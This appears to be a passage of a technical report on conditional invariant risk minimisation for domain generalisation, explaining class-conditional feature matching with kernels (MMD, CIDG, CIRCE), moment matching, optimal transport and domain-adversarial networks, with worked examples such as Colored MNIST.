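# Conditional invariant risk minimisation for domain generalisation: how class-conditional matching works and where it fails

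## Predicting in an unseen domain, and three kinds of invariance

Conditional invariant risk minimisation trains a classifier on data from several sources so that it also works on a source not seen in training. The network should rely on features whose distribution within each class is the same in every source. For example, if the task is to detect a disease in scans from different hospitals, the feature values of healthy patients should have the same distribution at each hospital, and so should those of sick patients. This report uses the term for any method that minimises prediction error under this class-by-class constraint, since it doesn't name one standard algorithm. Such methods may or may not include the extra penalty of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a 2019 method based on a related idea of invariance.

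A domain (or environment) is a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y, such as one hospital or one style of image. In *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2018) define domain generalisation as learning a classifier from labelled samples of several related source domains and applying it to a related but unseen target domain. In one of their examples, the mix of cell types varies from patient to patient, and a classifier trained on earlier patients has to work on new ones. In domain adaptation, a neighbouring task, the learner also sees unlabelled inputs from the target domain.

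The usual network for this has an encoder g, which turns an input X into a representation Z = g(X), a vector of features, and a classifier h, which turns Z into a prediction. The baseline way to train both is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the data from all source domains and minimises the average loss. Pooling discards the record of which example came from which domain. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, which introduced IRM, argue that this record is what makes it possible to tell stable features from accidental ones.

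### Spurious features and Colored MNIST

A feature is spurious if it predicts the label in the source domains but its relation to the label changes in the target. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) gives the example of a model that screened retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of dilating eye drops affected the photographs. Suppose staff more often leave the light on for patients with poor eyesight. Brightness then predicts disease, and ERM will use it, even though staff at another clinic may not do this.

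Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, an artificial test case in which they controlled the strength of the spurious feature. They gave each MNIST image of a handwritten digit a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped that label with probability 0.25, so even perfect digit recognition gives the right label only 75% of the time. They coloured each image according to the resulting label, red for 1 and green for 0, but swapped the colour with probability 0.2 in one training domain, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test domain. The two classes are about equally common in all three domains.

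A rule that uses only colour is therefore right 80% and 90% of the time in the training domains, more often than a rule that uses only the digit, but 10% of the time in the test domain. Arjovsky and colleagues found that a network trained with ERM reached 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. A network given only greyscale images reached 73.5% and 73.0%. IRM came fairly close to that, at 70.8% and 66.9%, with no instruction to ignore colour. Such a complete reversal is probably much harsher than most real shifts. It makes the failure easy to see but does not show how often ERM fails this way in practice.

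### Marginal, conditional and predictive invariance

What should "the same in every domain" mean for a representation? Wang and Veitch sort the literature by three conditions, each a statement of statistical independence (written ⊥) that involves the representation Z, the label Y and a variable E for the domain:

- Marginal invariance is Z ⊥ E, so P(Z) is the same in every domain. Someone who saw only a patient's features could not do better than chance at guessing the hospital.
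- Conditional invariance is Z ⊥ E | Y, so P(Z|Y) is the same in every domain. The features may give some hint of the hospital, but none beyond what the diagnosis already gives.
- Predictive invariance is Y ⊥ E | Z, so P(Y|Z) is the same in every domain. A given set of feature values means the same risk of disease at every hospital. This is the condition behind IRM, which enforces a weaker version of it.

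The conditions look alike and are not interchangeable. In Colored MNIST the flip rates fix all the relevant quantities, if one takes the classes to be exactly balanced:

| | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all images that are red | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share of class 1 that is red | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Share of red images that are in class 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
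| Share of all images that show 5 to 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share of class 1 that shows 5 to 9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Share of images of 5 to 9 that are in class 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A representation that consists of colour alone satisfies marginal invariance, even in the test domain, where it predicts very poorly. It violates the other two conditions, which is already visible in training as a difference between 0.8 and 0.9. Digit shape satisfies all three conditions.

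Shape does well because neither the mix of digits nor the balance of classes changes between domains. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|Z) = P(Z|Y)P(Y)/P(Z), so if P(Z|Y) and P(Y) are both constant across domains, P(Z) and P(Y|Z) are too. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore accept that matching P(Z|Y) could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does. When the class proportions P(Y) differ between domains, which is called label shift, a useful representation generally cannot keep P(Z), P(Z|Y) and P(Y|Z) all constant.

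### Why the comparison has to be within classes

Many early methods aimed at marginal invariance, which can be checked without labels but forces classification errors under label shift. Suppose that 50% of patients at one hospital and 80% at another are positive, and that training has made P(Z) identical at the two. The classifier h receives only Z, so it must call the same share q of patients positive at both hospitals. At each hospital, the error rate is at least the gap between q and the true share of positives, because the gap is the difference between the shares of false positives and false negatives among all patients, and the error rate is their sum. The two error rates are therefore at least |q − 0.5| and |q − 0.8|, which add up to at least 0.3 for any q. With q = 0.5, the first hospital's error rate can be zero, but the second's is at least 0.3; with q = 0.65, both are at least 0.15.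 The matched network makes these errors even if the scans completely determine the diagnosis, so that an unconstrained network could classify every patient correctly.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, give the general form as their Theorem 4.1. For two domains,

D(P₁(Y), P₂(Y)) ≤ D(P₁(Z), P₂(Z)) + L₁ + L₂

where D is a distance between distributions and L₁ and L₂ are the losses of the same network in the two domains. The reasoning goes from the true labels in domain 1 to the predicted labels in domain 1, from there to the predicted labels in domain 2, and on to the true labels in domain 2. Prediction error bounds the distance between true and predicted labels within a domain. The distance between the two sets of predictions cannot exceed the distance between the representations, since h cannot produce a difference that is absent from Z. In the hospital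 example, take D to be total variation (the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event) and the loss to be the error rate. The left side is then 0.3 and the first term on the right is zero, which leaves 0.3 for the errors. The exact form varies with the distance: in the version for the Hellinger distance, the square roots of the losses take the place of the losses.

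The result goes back to *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses the Jensen–Shannon distance d, a symmetric measure that runs from 0 to 1, and proves that the two error rates sum to at least ½(d(Y) − d(Z))² whenever the label distributions are further apart than the representations. For the two hospitals this is only about 0.04, so the bound can be very loose, and Zhao and colleagues say it is not the tightest possible. It still matters because it rises as the representations are brought closer together while d(Y) stays fixed. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues concluded that methods which match P(Z) while minimising source error are "fundamentally flawed" under label shift.

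Zhao and colleagues trained a network that matches P(Z) to transfer digit recognition between three image datasets (MNIST, USPS and SVHN) with different class proportions. In the four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly, within about ten iterations, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept improving. This pattern is consistent with the bound. The decline could have other causes, though they saw similar behaviour on data they had deliberately unbalanced.

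Equal class proportions do not make marginal matching safe either. Zhao and colleagues give an example on the number line. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 in the upper half of the interval. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the lower half. Each domain is half positive, and the rule "label 1 between −½ and 3/2" classifies both without error. Now let the encoder add 1 to the source inputs and subtract 1 from the target inputs. Both domains then have the same uniform distribution between 0 and 1, but each point has opposite labels in the two domains. Every classifier on this representation is therefore wrong about each point in exactly one domain, so its two error rates sum to 1. The lower bound is still zero, because the class proportions agree. The training loss would expose the problem if both domains had labels, as source domains do in domain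 generalisation, but it cannot do so when the target is unlabelled.

Comparing the domains within each class deals with both difficulties. In the number-line example, class 1 occupies the upper half of the interval in the source and the lower half in the target, so P(Z|Y) differs as much as possible and the encoder fails the test. In the hospital example, P(Z) is a mixture of the positive and negative distributions, weighted 50:50 at one hospital and 80:20 at the other. Conditional invariance requires each of these distributions to match across hospitals but lets the weights differ, so P(Z) can differ as much as the labels require and a perfect classifier is possible again. Vuong and colleagues nevertheless count class-conditional alignment among the methods that their theorem puts at risk. That seems too strong a reading of Theorem 4.1, which contains a term for P(Z) but none for P(Z|Y).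 Class-conditional matching does fail in some cases, but for other reasons.

### The training objective and its origins

Wang and Veitch write the aim as a constrained problem: minimise the prediction loss over all representations that satisfy the chosen independence condition. Neural networks are easier to train with a penalty than with a hard constraint, so in practice the methods minimise a sum over the m source domains,

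R₁(h∘g) + … + Rₘ(h∘g) + β · D

where Rₛ is the risk, or average loss, in source domain s, and D now stands for some measure of how much P(Z|Y) differs between the source domains, added up over the classes. The methods differ mainly in their choice of D. To compute it, one sorts the examples by class and compares the features of class 1 in one domain with those of class 1 in another, then does the same for every other class.

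The weight β controls the trade-off between accuracy and invariance. When β = 0 and the source domains are the same size, the objective is plain ERM. An encoder that maps every input to the same point has zero penalty but predicts nothing, so only the risk terms keep the representation informative. In Colored MNIST, predicting from colour instead of digit raises average accuracy over the two training domains from 75% to 85%. The penalty counts against colour because 80% of class 1 is red in one domain and 90% in the other. β has to be large enough for the penalty on this modest difference to outweigh the ten-point gain in training accuracy.

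The idea of comparing domains class by class came from domain adaptation. In *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), Zhang and colleagues distinguished cases where only P(Y) changes, where only P(X|Y) changes, within limits, and where both change. They corrected for the changes by reweighting or transforming the training examples. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* (2016), Gong, Zhang and colleagues moved towards learning a representation. They assumed that the label causes the input and searched for components of X whose distribution given Y is invariant after a suitable shift and rescaling, while estimating how P(Y) had changed. Without target labels, they could not compare the classes directly. As Li and colleagues point out, they had to match marginal distributions instead and rely on untestable assumptions.

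Domain generalisation removes that obstacle, since every source domain comes with labels. Two methods from 2018, by largely the same group, used these labels to compare P(Z|Y) across the source domains. Li and colleagues measured the differences with kernels, and *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks* used a network trained to predict the domain. However, the learner has no target data, so it can measure and penalise differences among the sources but has to assume that the sources agree with the target. Li and colleagues explicitly assume that P(Z|Y) is the same in every source domain and in the target, and that the pooled sources have the target's class proportions. Under these assumptions, the joint distribution of Z and Y is the same in the pooled sources and the target.

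## Matching class-conditional distributions with kernels, moments and transport

In practice, we only have samples from P(Z|Y), in the form of a set of feature vectors for each class in each domain. The penalty D therefore has to compare sets of points, and it needs a gradient so that training can change the encoder to bring the sets closer together. Li and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the averages of two sets after a kernel maps each point into a space with many more dimensions.

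### From samples to a penalty

A kernel k(a, b) measures how similar two points are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the bandwidth σ. Every such kernel has a map φ, often into infinitely many dimensions, for which k(a, b) is the inner product of φ(a) and φ(b). The kernel mean embedding represents a whole distribution P as a single point, μ_P = 𝔼[φ(z)], which is the average of φ(z) over z drawn from P.

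Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define the MMD between P and Q as the largest gap between the two distributions' average values of f, over all functions f of norm at most 1 in the kernel's function space. They prove that this gap equals the distance between the mean embeddings, ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖. Multiplying out the square gives

MMD² = 𝔼 k(z, z′) + 𝔼 k(w, w′) − 2 𝔼 k(z, w)

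where z and z′ are independent draws from P, and w and w′ from Q. The map φ has dropped out, and only similarities between pairs of points remain. For n₁ points from P and n₂ points from Q, the usual unbiased estimate replaces each expectation with an average over pairs:

(1/n₁(n₁ − 1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/n₂(n₂ − 1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ) − (2/n₁n₂) Σᵢ,ⱼ k(zᵢ, wⱼ)

Suppose Z is a single number and σ = 1. Two positive patients at hospital A have the features 0 and 1, and two at hospital B have 2 and 3. The similarity within each hospital is exp(−½) = 0.607. The four similarities across hospitals are 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, which average 0.222. The estimate is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.77.

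The unbiased estimate can be negative. If the positive patients had the features 0 and 1 at both hospitals, it would be −0.39, because the formula leaves out each point's similarity to itself but counts the exact matches across hospitals. Including the self-comparisons gives an estimate that is never negative and is zero in this example. But this estimate is too large on average, and the excess grows as the samples shrink and as the points within a class spread out. With small samples, an encoder can therefore lower it just by moving the points in each class closer together.

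To get a penalty for the whole data set, one repeats the calculation for each class and each pair of domains. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Generalization via Multidomain Discriminant Analysis*, take the average. For C classes and m source domains, with μⱼˢ the embedding of class j in domain s,

D = (2 / Cm(m − 1)) Σⱼ Σₛ﹤ₜ ‖μⱼˢ − μⱼᵗ‖²

They prove that, if the kernel is characteristic, D is zero if and only if every class has the same distribution in all source domains. A kernel is characteristic if no two distinct distributions have the same mean embedding, and the Gaussian kernel meets this condition. In a neural network, the kernel acts on Z = g(X), and the gradient of D passes through the kernel values to the encoder. D can be the only penalty added to the risk, but class-conditional matching can also be combined with the IRM penalty. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with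 Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does the latter.

The theorem applies only when D is exactly zero, and a small positive value is weak evidence that the distributions match. Dividing all the features in the hospital example by ten lowers the estimate from 0.77 to 0.034 without losing information, and the classifier can undo the change by multiplying its weights by ten. An encoder trained with a fixed bandwidth σ can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking its features. Setting σ in proportion to the typical distance between points, or normalising the features, prevents this.

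### Conditional Invariant Domain Generalization

Li and colleagues' method, Conditional Invariant Domain Generalization (CIDG), predates the routine use of such penalties in deep networks and solves for the representation directly. It starts from fixed input features and learns a map

g(x) = Bᵀ (k(x₁, x), …, k(xₙ, x))

where x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs from all source domains. The matrix B, with one row for each training example and one column for each new feature, is all that CIDG has to find. Four quantities determine it.

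The class-conditional scatter is the squared distance from each domain's embedding of a class to the mean embedding of that class across domains, averaged over domains and summed over classes. The sum of squared distances to a mean is proportional to the sum of squared distances between all pairs, so the scatter equals the penalty D above up to a constant factor.

Li and colleagues warn that this term easily overfits when a class has few examples. They therefore add the scatter of the prior-normalised marginal, the mixture that a domain would have if all its classes were equally common:

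P_Nˢ(X) = (1/C) Σⱼ Pˢ(X | Y = j)

The mixture weights the classes 50:50 both for a hospital with 80% positive patients and for one with 50%, so label shift does not count as a difference between them. If the classes are already balanced, the mixture is the ordinary marginal distribution.

The embedding of this mixture is the average of the class embeddings, so the added term is zero whenever the class-conditional scatter is zero. The term therefore imposes no new condition, but it gives extra weight to shifts that all classes share. For example, when a camera brightens the images in every class, the resulting shifts point in the same direction and add up in the average, while independent sampling errors in the separate classes partly cancel. This only partly solves the problem of small samples, because the average gives a class with five examples the same weight as one with five hundred.

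The other two quantities come from kernel Fisher discriminant analysis, a standard way to find features that separate classes. The between-class scatter measures how far the class means lie from the overall mean, with more weight on larger classes. The within-class scatter measures how far individual examples lie from their class mean. CIDG trains no classifier while it learns the features, so it uses these two terms to separate the classes, where a network's training objective would use the risk.

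CIDG then chooses B to maximise

Tr(BᵀPB) / Tr(Bᵀ(γH + αL + Q)B)

where P and Q are the matrices for the between-class and within-class scatter, H is the matrix for the class-conditional scatter, and L is the one for the prior-normalised marginal. Validation data determine the weights γ and α. Multiplying B by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so shrinking the features gains nothing. It also means that one can fix the denominator at 1, which turns the task into a generalised eigenvalue problem,

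PB = (γH + αL + Q)BΓ

Each eigenvalue on the diagonal of Γ is the ratio of class separation to unwanted variation along one direction, and CIDG keeps the directions with the largest ratios. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of the right-hand matrix stabilises the solution. To classify a new image, CIDG computes its kernel values with all the training images, applies B, rescales the result and assigns the label of the nearest neighbours. The solution needs no gradient descent, but the matrices have a row and a column for every training example, which rules out very large data sets.

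Li and colleagues first tested CIDG on points in the plane, with three classes that each formed a Gaussian cluster. The domains differed mainly by a shift to the right. The centre of class 1, for example, was at horizontal position 1 in one source domain, 3.5 in the other and 8 in the target. The class proportions also differed between the sources. CIDG reached 86.67% accuracy in the target, the highest of the methods compared. Scatter component analysis (SCA), which uses similar Fisher terms and matches the marginal distribution, confused two of the classes.

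Their larger test used VLCS, which consists of four photograph collections with five classes in common (bird, car, chair, dog and person). A pre-trained network supplied the input features. CIDG was the most accurate method on 9 of the 10 combinations of source and target collections. The results with three source collections, in per cent, were:

| Target collection | Nearest neighbour | Kernel PCA | Undo-Bias | SCA | CIDG |
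|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC2007 | 53.27 | 58.62 | 57.73 | 57.48 | 65.65 |
| LabelMe | 50.35 | 53.80 | 58.16 | 52.07 | 60.43 |
| Caltech-101 | 76.82 | 85.84 | 82.18 | 70.39 | 91.12 |
| SUN09 | 51.78 | 53.23 | 55.02 | 54.46 | 60.85 |

With VOC2007 as the target, the next best method was kernel principal component analysis (PCA), which scored 58.62% and ignores both class and domain labels. It also won the one combination that CIDG lost, 58.50% to 55.65%. SCA is the more informative comparison because it shares the Fisher terms with CIDG, and CIDG beat it by 6 to 21 points in the table. This is reasonable evidence for comparing domains within each class instead of as a whole. The tests are now mainly of historical interest because they used fixed image features from an early network.

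Hu and colleagues extended CIDG after noting that bringing each class together across domains can also bring different classes together, which they call a major source of lost performance in earlier kernel methods. CIDG's between-class scatter works against this but gives little weight to small classes. Hu and colleagues added a term that pushes every pair of class means apart with equal weight. They also dropped the marginal term and the assumption that class proportions stay constant.

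### Matching only means and covariances

A simpler penalty compares the mean of each class across domains, and perhaps the covariance matrix too. This is a special case of MMD. With the inner product a·b as the kernel, MMD is the distance between the means, and with the kernel (1 + a·b)² it also covers variances and covariances. This penalty requires estimating fewer quantities, so it is less noisy than comparing entire distributions, but it does not penalise differences beyond the second moments.

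A feature can have the same mean and variance in two domains but different distributions. Suppose it equals −1 or 1 with equal probability in the first domain, while in the second it equals 0 with probability ¾ and −2 or 2 with probability ⅛ each. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1 in both, but a classifier that responds to values near 0 would respond to three-quarters of the examples in the second domain and none in the first. Gretton and colleagues similarly note that a degree-two polynomial kernel gives an MMD of zero for distributions that differ only in kurtosis (roughly, how heavy their tails are). A Gaussian kernel detects the difference.

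If each class has a Gaussian distribution, the mean and covariance describe it completely. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, studied a model in which r invariant features and many more spurious features are Gaussian within each class. A linear map mixes these features to produce the input. The means and covariances of the spurious features vary between domains, and the covariances contain a random component.

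Chen and colleagues' algorithm works in rounds, each with a new group of source domains. In each round, it finds the largest set of perpendicular directions along which each class's second moments agree across the group, and discards the rest. It stops when r directions remain. The second moments of a combination of spurious features may match by chance in one group of domains, but they are unlikely to match again in the next. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm recovers the best invariant classifier from a number of domains that grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. They roughly estimate that matching all domains at once would need more than d/r domains, where d is the total number of features.

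The proof assumes unlimited data in every domain and a known r. The algorithm also differs from CORAL, a widely used method that matches feature means and covariances while training the classifier. CORAL does all the matching at once and does not require perpendicular directions of fixed length, so its constraints do not prevent the features from shrinking. Chen and colleagues offer their theorem as support for feature matching in general, but it does not directly cover CORAL as people use it.

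### Penalising variance within a class or an object

What if nobody recorded the domain? Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, instead use the fact that some images show the same object. They group the examples that share both a class and an identifier, such as all photographs of one person wearing glasses. They then penalise the variance of the network's output f within each group:

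(1/G) Σⱼ (1/|Sⱼ|) Σᵢ∈Sⱼ (f(xᵢ) − f̄ⱼ)²

where S₁ to S_G are the groups and f̄ⱼ is the average output in group j. Lighting, posture and image quality change between photographs of one person, so an output that depends on them has a high variance. An example without an identifier forms a group of its own and adds nothing to the penalty.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tested the penalty on detecting glasses in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They lowered the image quality of the training photographs with glasses, then reversed this pattern in a second test set. A network trained on the pooled data had an error rate of 2% when the pattern held and 65% when it was reversed. The penalty, which used 5,000 grouped observations among 20,000 images, cut the error rate under the reversed pattern to 28% but raised it under the original pattern to 13%.

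In a second experiment, glasses were a misleading clue to whether a photograph showed a man or a woman. Grouping 500 of the 16,982 observations reduced the error on the reversed test set from 38.54% to 24.07%. The error also depended on which photographs were grouped. When all the grouped photographs showed men, it was 35.68% with the penalty and 49.41% without it.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also tried grouping by class alone, which needs no identifiers, but this gave no improvement on the reversed test set. The variance within a class includes legitimate differences between people as well as differences in style, and a penalty on the total does not separate them. Penalising this variance also does not match distributions across domains, because two domains can have equally small variances but very different distributions, and an invariant feature can have a large variance.

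With identifiers, the penalty is stricter than conditional invariance in one respect, because it discourages any change in the output between two pictures of the same person. Conditional invariance allows such changes if they are distributed in the same way in every domain. However, the penalty does not discourage the use of a spurious feature that stays fixed within each group. If every photograph of a given person came from the same camera, the network could rely on differences between cameras without increasing the penalty.

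### Optimal transport

Optimal transport compares two sets of points by finding the way to move one onto the other with the least movement, measured here by average squared distance. In the hospital example, moving 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 gives an average of 4, and no other pairing gives less. If hospital B's features were 20 and 21 instead, the average would be 400. The MMD estimate with σ = 1 would rise only from 0.77 to 1.21 and stay there for any greater distance, because all the similarities across hospitals are practically zero. Its gradient would then be practically zero too, giving training no usable direction in which to move the features, while the average squared distance would still have a useful gradient.

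Solving the exact problem at each training step is slow, so methods commonly add an entropy term. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, whose method MESSI matches only selected groups of domains, use

W_ε(P, Q) = min over γ of 𝔼‖z − w‖² + ε · KL(γ ‖ P ⊗ Q)

Here γ is a transport plan, a joint distribution that specifies how much probability mass moves from each point in P to each point in Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL penalises plans that differ from independent pairing, P ⊗ Q. As with MMD, one sums the transport costs over classes and pairs of domains.

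The entropy term makes the calculation easier but the comparison less precise. As ε grows, the best plan approaches independent pairing, and the cost approaches the squared distance between the means plus the total variance of each distribution. This limit does not capture differences in shape, and it is not zero even when the distributions are identical. For the features 0 and 1 at both hospitals, it is 0.5. The encoder can reduce this remaining cost only by compressing the class, so a large ε partly turns the matching penalty into a variance penalty. A standard correction is to subtract the cost of transporting each distribution to itself.

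### Many comparisons, few examples

With six source domains and ten classes, there are 15 pairs of domains and so 150 comparisons. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of domains, and the time for each MMD estimate grows with the square of the number of points. This computation is manageable for MMD because all the comparisons can share one table of kernel values for the minibatch (the small random sample used in one training step). A more serious problem is that each comparison has little data. If a minibatch has 32 examples from each domain and a class makes up 5% of them, it contains an average of 1.6 examples of that class per domain, while the unbiased estimate needs at least two.

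The smaller sample limits how far the noise in an MMD estimate can fall, however many examples come from the other domain. Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, derived how this noise depends on the two sample sizes. Their result implies that, when the distributions agree, the typical error in large samples is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂. With ten positive patients from each hospital, the sum is 0.2. Raising one sample to a thousand reduces it to 0.101, about the same as having twenty patients from each.

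Discarding extra examples from the larger sample is still wasteful. Wei and colleagues tested whether MMD could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from those in its later replica, CIFAR-10.1, after training a kernel on 1,000 images from the replica and 8,000 from the original. The test detected the difference 99.9% of the time when it used the unequal samples in full, compared with 82.1% when it used equal-sized batches. This suggests that a training penalty should compare all available examples of a class and, where possible, use minibatches with enough of the rare ones.

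### CIRCE and continuous labels

Sorting by class is impossible when the label is continuous, such as a patient's blood pressure, because hardly any two examples have the same label. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin, Deka and colleagues, 2022) solves this with a measure called CIRCE (Conditional Independence Regression Covariance), which also allows the domain variable E to be continuous, such as the angle of the light in a photograph.

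CIRCE rests on a 1980 result by the statistician J. J. Daudin. Z is independent of E given Y if and only if

𝔼[a(Z) · (b(E, Y) − 𝔼[b(E, Y) | Y])] = 0

for all square-integrable functions a and b. The bracket on the right is a residual, the part of the information about the domain that the label does not predict. Let b be 1 for hospital A and 0 for hospital B, and suppose that 80% of positive patients come from A. A positive patient's residual is then 0.2 at A and −0.8 at B. If positive patients have the same features at both hospitals, the contributions 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.2 × (−0.8) cancel for every function a. If the features differ, some function a reveals it.

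The residual does not involve Z, so it does not change as the encoder learns. Pogodin and colleagues therefore estimate the conditional expectation once, before training, by kernel ridge regression (regression on kernel features with a penalty on large coefficients) from Y to features of E on a held-out set. At each training step they compute, for a minibatch of n examples,

CIRCE = (1/n(n − 1)) Σᵢ,ⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) · k(yᵢ, yⱼ) · rᵢⱼ

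where rᵢⱼ is the inner product of the residuals of examples i and j, and add this to the loss with a chosen weight. With sufficiently rich kernels, such as Gaussian ones, the exact value is zero if and only if conditional independence holds.

The factor k(yᵢ, yⱼ) replaces the sorting into classes, since pairs with similar labels count most. If the labels are discrete, this factor can be set to 1 for pairs in the same class and 0 otherwise. For two domains and the hospital indicator b, the sum then reduces to a weighted sum of the squared MMDs of the separate classes (in the version with self-comparisons). Each class's weight is the square of its share of the data times p²(1 − p)², where p is the fraction of the class that comes from the first domain. This weighting reduces the noise from rare classes, but for the same p, a mismatch in a class with a 5% share counts only a hundredth as much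 as one in a class with a 50% share. CIDG has the opposite bias because it weights all classes equally, however few examples they have.

Earlier measures of conditional dependence also need a regression that involves the learned features and must be repeated for every minibatch. The Hilbert–Schmidt Conditional Independence Criterion (HSCIC) needs three times as many regressions as CIRCE, two of them at every step. CIRCE still requires a difficult estimate, but makes it on the held-out set. In the favourable case that Pogodin and colleagues analyse, the regression error shrinks with the fourth root of the size of that set, so halving the error takes sixteen times as much data.

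Pogodin and colleagues compared CIRCE with HSCIC and with the Generalised Covariance Measure (GCM), which correlates the residuals of ordinary regressions. One task was to predict a shape's vertical position in an image when its horizontal position was related to it in the training images but not in the test images. When that relation was linear, CIRCE and GCM performed about equally well and HSCIC did worse. When it was nonlinear, CIRCE did best and GCM did poorly, because the horizontal position was uncorrelated with the residual that GCM uses. CIRCE had only a small advantage over HSCIC in estimating camera pose from photographs of faces with misleading lighting. In a synthetic test with a 20-dimensional label, HSCIC failed completely. All these experiments used a measured nuisance variable instead of separate domains, so they are stronger evidence that CIRCE enforces conditional independence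 than that it improves predictions in a new domain, such as a new hospital.

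## Matching class-conditional distributions with a domain classifier

A kernel penalty compares domains using a similarity measure chosen before training, while the adversarial alternative learns the comparison. A second network, the discriminator, predicts an example's domain from its features Z and label Y. If it can distinguish two hospitals among patients with the same diagnosis, P(Z|Y) differs between the hospitals. Training adjusts the discriminator to predict the domain as well as possible, and the encoder to make those predictions as poor as possible while keeping Z useful for predicting the label.

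The approach comes from the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), a domain adaptation method whose discriminator receives only Z. DANN therefore matches marginal distributions and has the problems with label shift described earlier. If the discriminator also receives the label, adversarial training aims to match the class-conditional distributions instead.

### What the game optimises

Let D(e | z, y) be the probability that the discriminator assigns to domain e. Its score is the average log-probability of the correct domain,

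V(D) = 𝔼[log D(E | Z, Y)]

The discriminator's updates raise this score and the encoder's updates lower it. For a fixed encoder, adding and subtracting log P(E | Z, Y) gives

V(D) = 𝔼[log P(E | Z, Y)] − 𝔼[KL(P(E | Z, Y) ‖ D(E | Z, Y))]

Only the last term depends on D. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when D equals the true probability P(E | Z, Y), so that is the best discriminator, D\*. Its score is −H(E | Z, Y), where H is the conditional entropy, here the uncertainty about the domain that remains once Z and Y are known. The conditional mutual information I(Z; E | Y) = H(E | Y) − H(E | Z, Y) is the amount by which the features reduce this uncertainty beyond what the label already does. Therefore

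V(D\*) = I(Z; E | Y) − H(E | Y)

H(E | Y) depends only on how many examples of each class came from each domain, which the encoder cannot change, so the encoder minimises I(Z; E | Y) when it trains against the best discriminator. This quantity is zero exactly when Z ⊥ E | Y. Guo and colleagues write it as a sum of divergences between P(Z | Y, E) and P(Z | Y), weighted by P(E, Y). *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) equivalently describes class-conditional methods as maximising the entropy of the domain given the label and the features.

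The constant H(E | Y) lets the game tolerate label shift. Suppose that 80% of positive patients come from hospital A. A discriminator that ignores the features and always gives A a probability of 0.8 scores −0.50 on average on these patients (with natural logarithms). The encoder cannot push the best discriminator's score below that. Removing information about the diagnosis from the features would not help the encoder, because the discriminator already receives the diagnosis as an input.

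The penalty can be very small, as in Colored MNIST. With two training domains of equal size, the best discriminator gives a red image of class 1 a 53% chance of coming from the second domain, because 80% of class 1 images are red in the first domain and 90% in the second. Colour adds only 0.010 to I(Z; E | Y), which has a maximum of 0.693. However, using colour as well as digit shape lowers the best achievable cross-entropy loss from 0.562 to 0.354. The penalty therefore needs a weight of about 21 before dropping colour reduces the total loss.

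### The conditional invariant adversarial network

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*. They called it CIDDG, but benchmarks list it as C-DANN or CDANN. For a task with C classes, it needs C + 2 classifiers on top of the encoder, one to predict the class and C + 1 to predict the domain (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023, *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*).

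Each class j has its own domain classifier Dⱼ, which sees only examples of that class and so does not need the label as an input. Its score is

Vⱼ = Σₛ (1/nₛⱼ) Σᵢ log Dⱼ(s | zᵢ)

where the inner sum runs over the nₛⱼ examples of class j in domain s. Dividing by nₛⱼ gives every domain the same weight. Li, Tian and colleagues prove that, with m domains and the best classifier, this score equals −m log m plus m times the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the domains' distributions. It reaches its minimum, −m log m, if and only if those distributions are identical. Summed over classes, the scores measure the conditional mutual information that the data would have if every combination of class and domain were equally common. A rare class thus counts as much as a common one, as in CIDG.

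The remaining domain classifier receives examples of all classes and compares the prior-normalised marginals, the same equal-class mixtures that CIDG uses. An example of class j in domain s has weight nₛ/(C · nₛⱼ), where nₛ is the size of the domain. At a hospital with 80 positive and 20 negative patients, each positive patient has weight 0.625 and each negative patient has weight 2.5, so each group has a total weight of 50. Li, Tian and colleagues added this classifier to limit overfitting to small classes, which is also why CIDG compares these mixtures.

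The full objective is

R(h∘g) + β (V₁ + … + V_C + V_norm)

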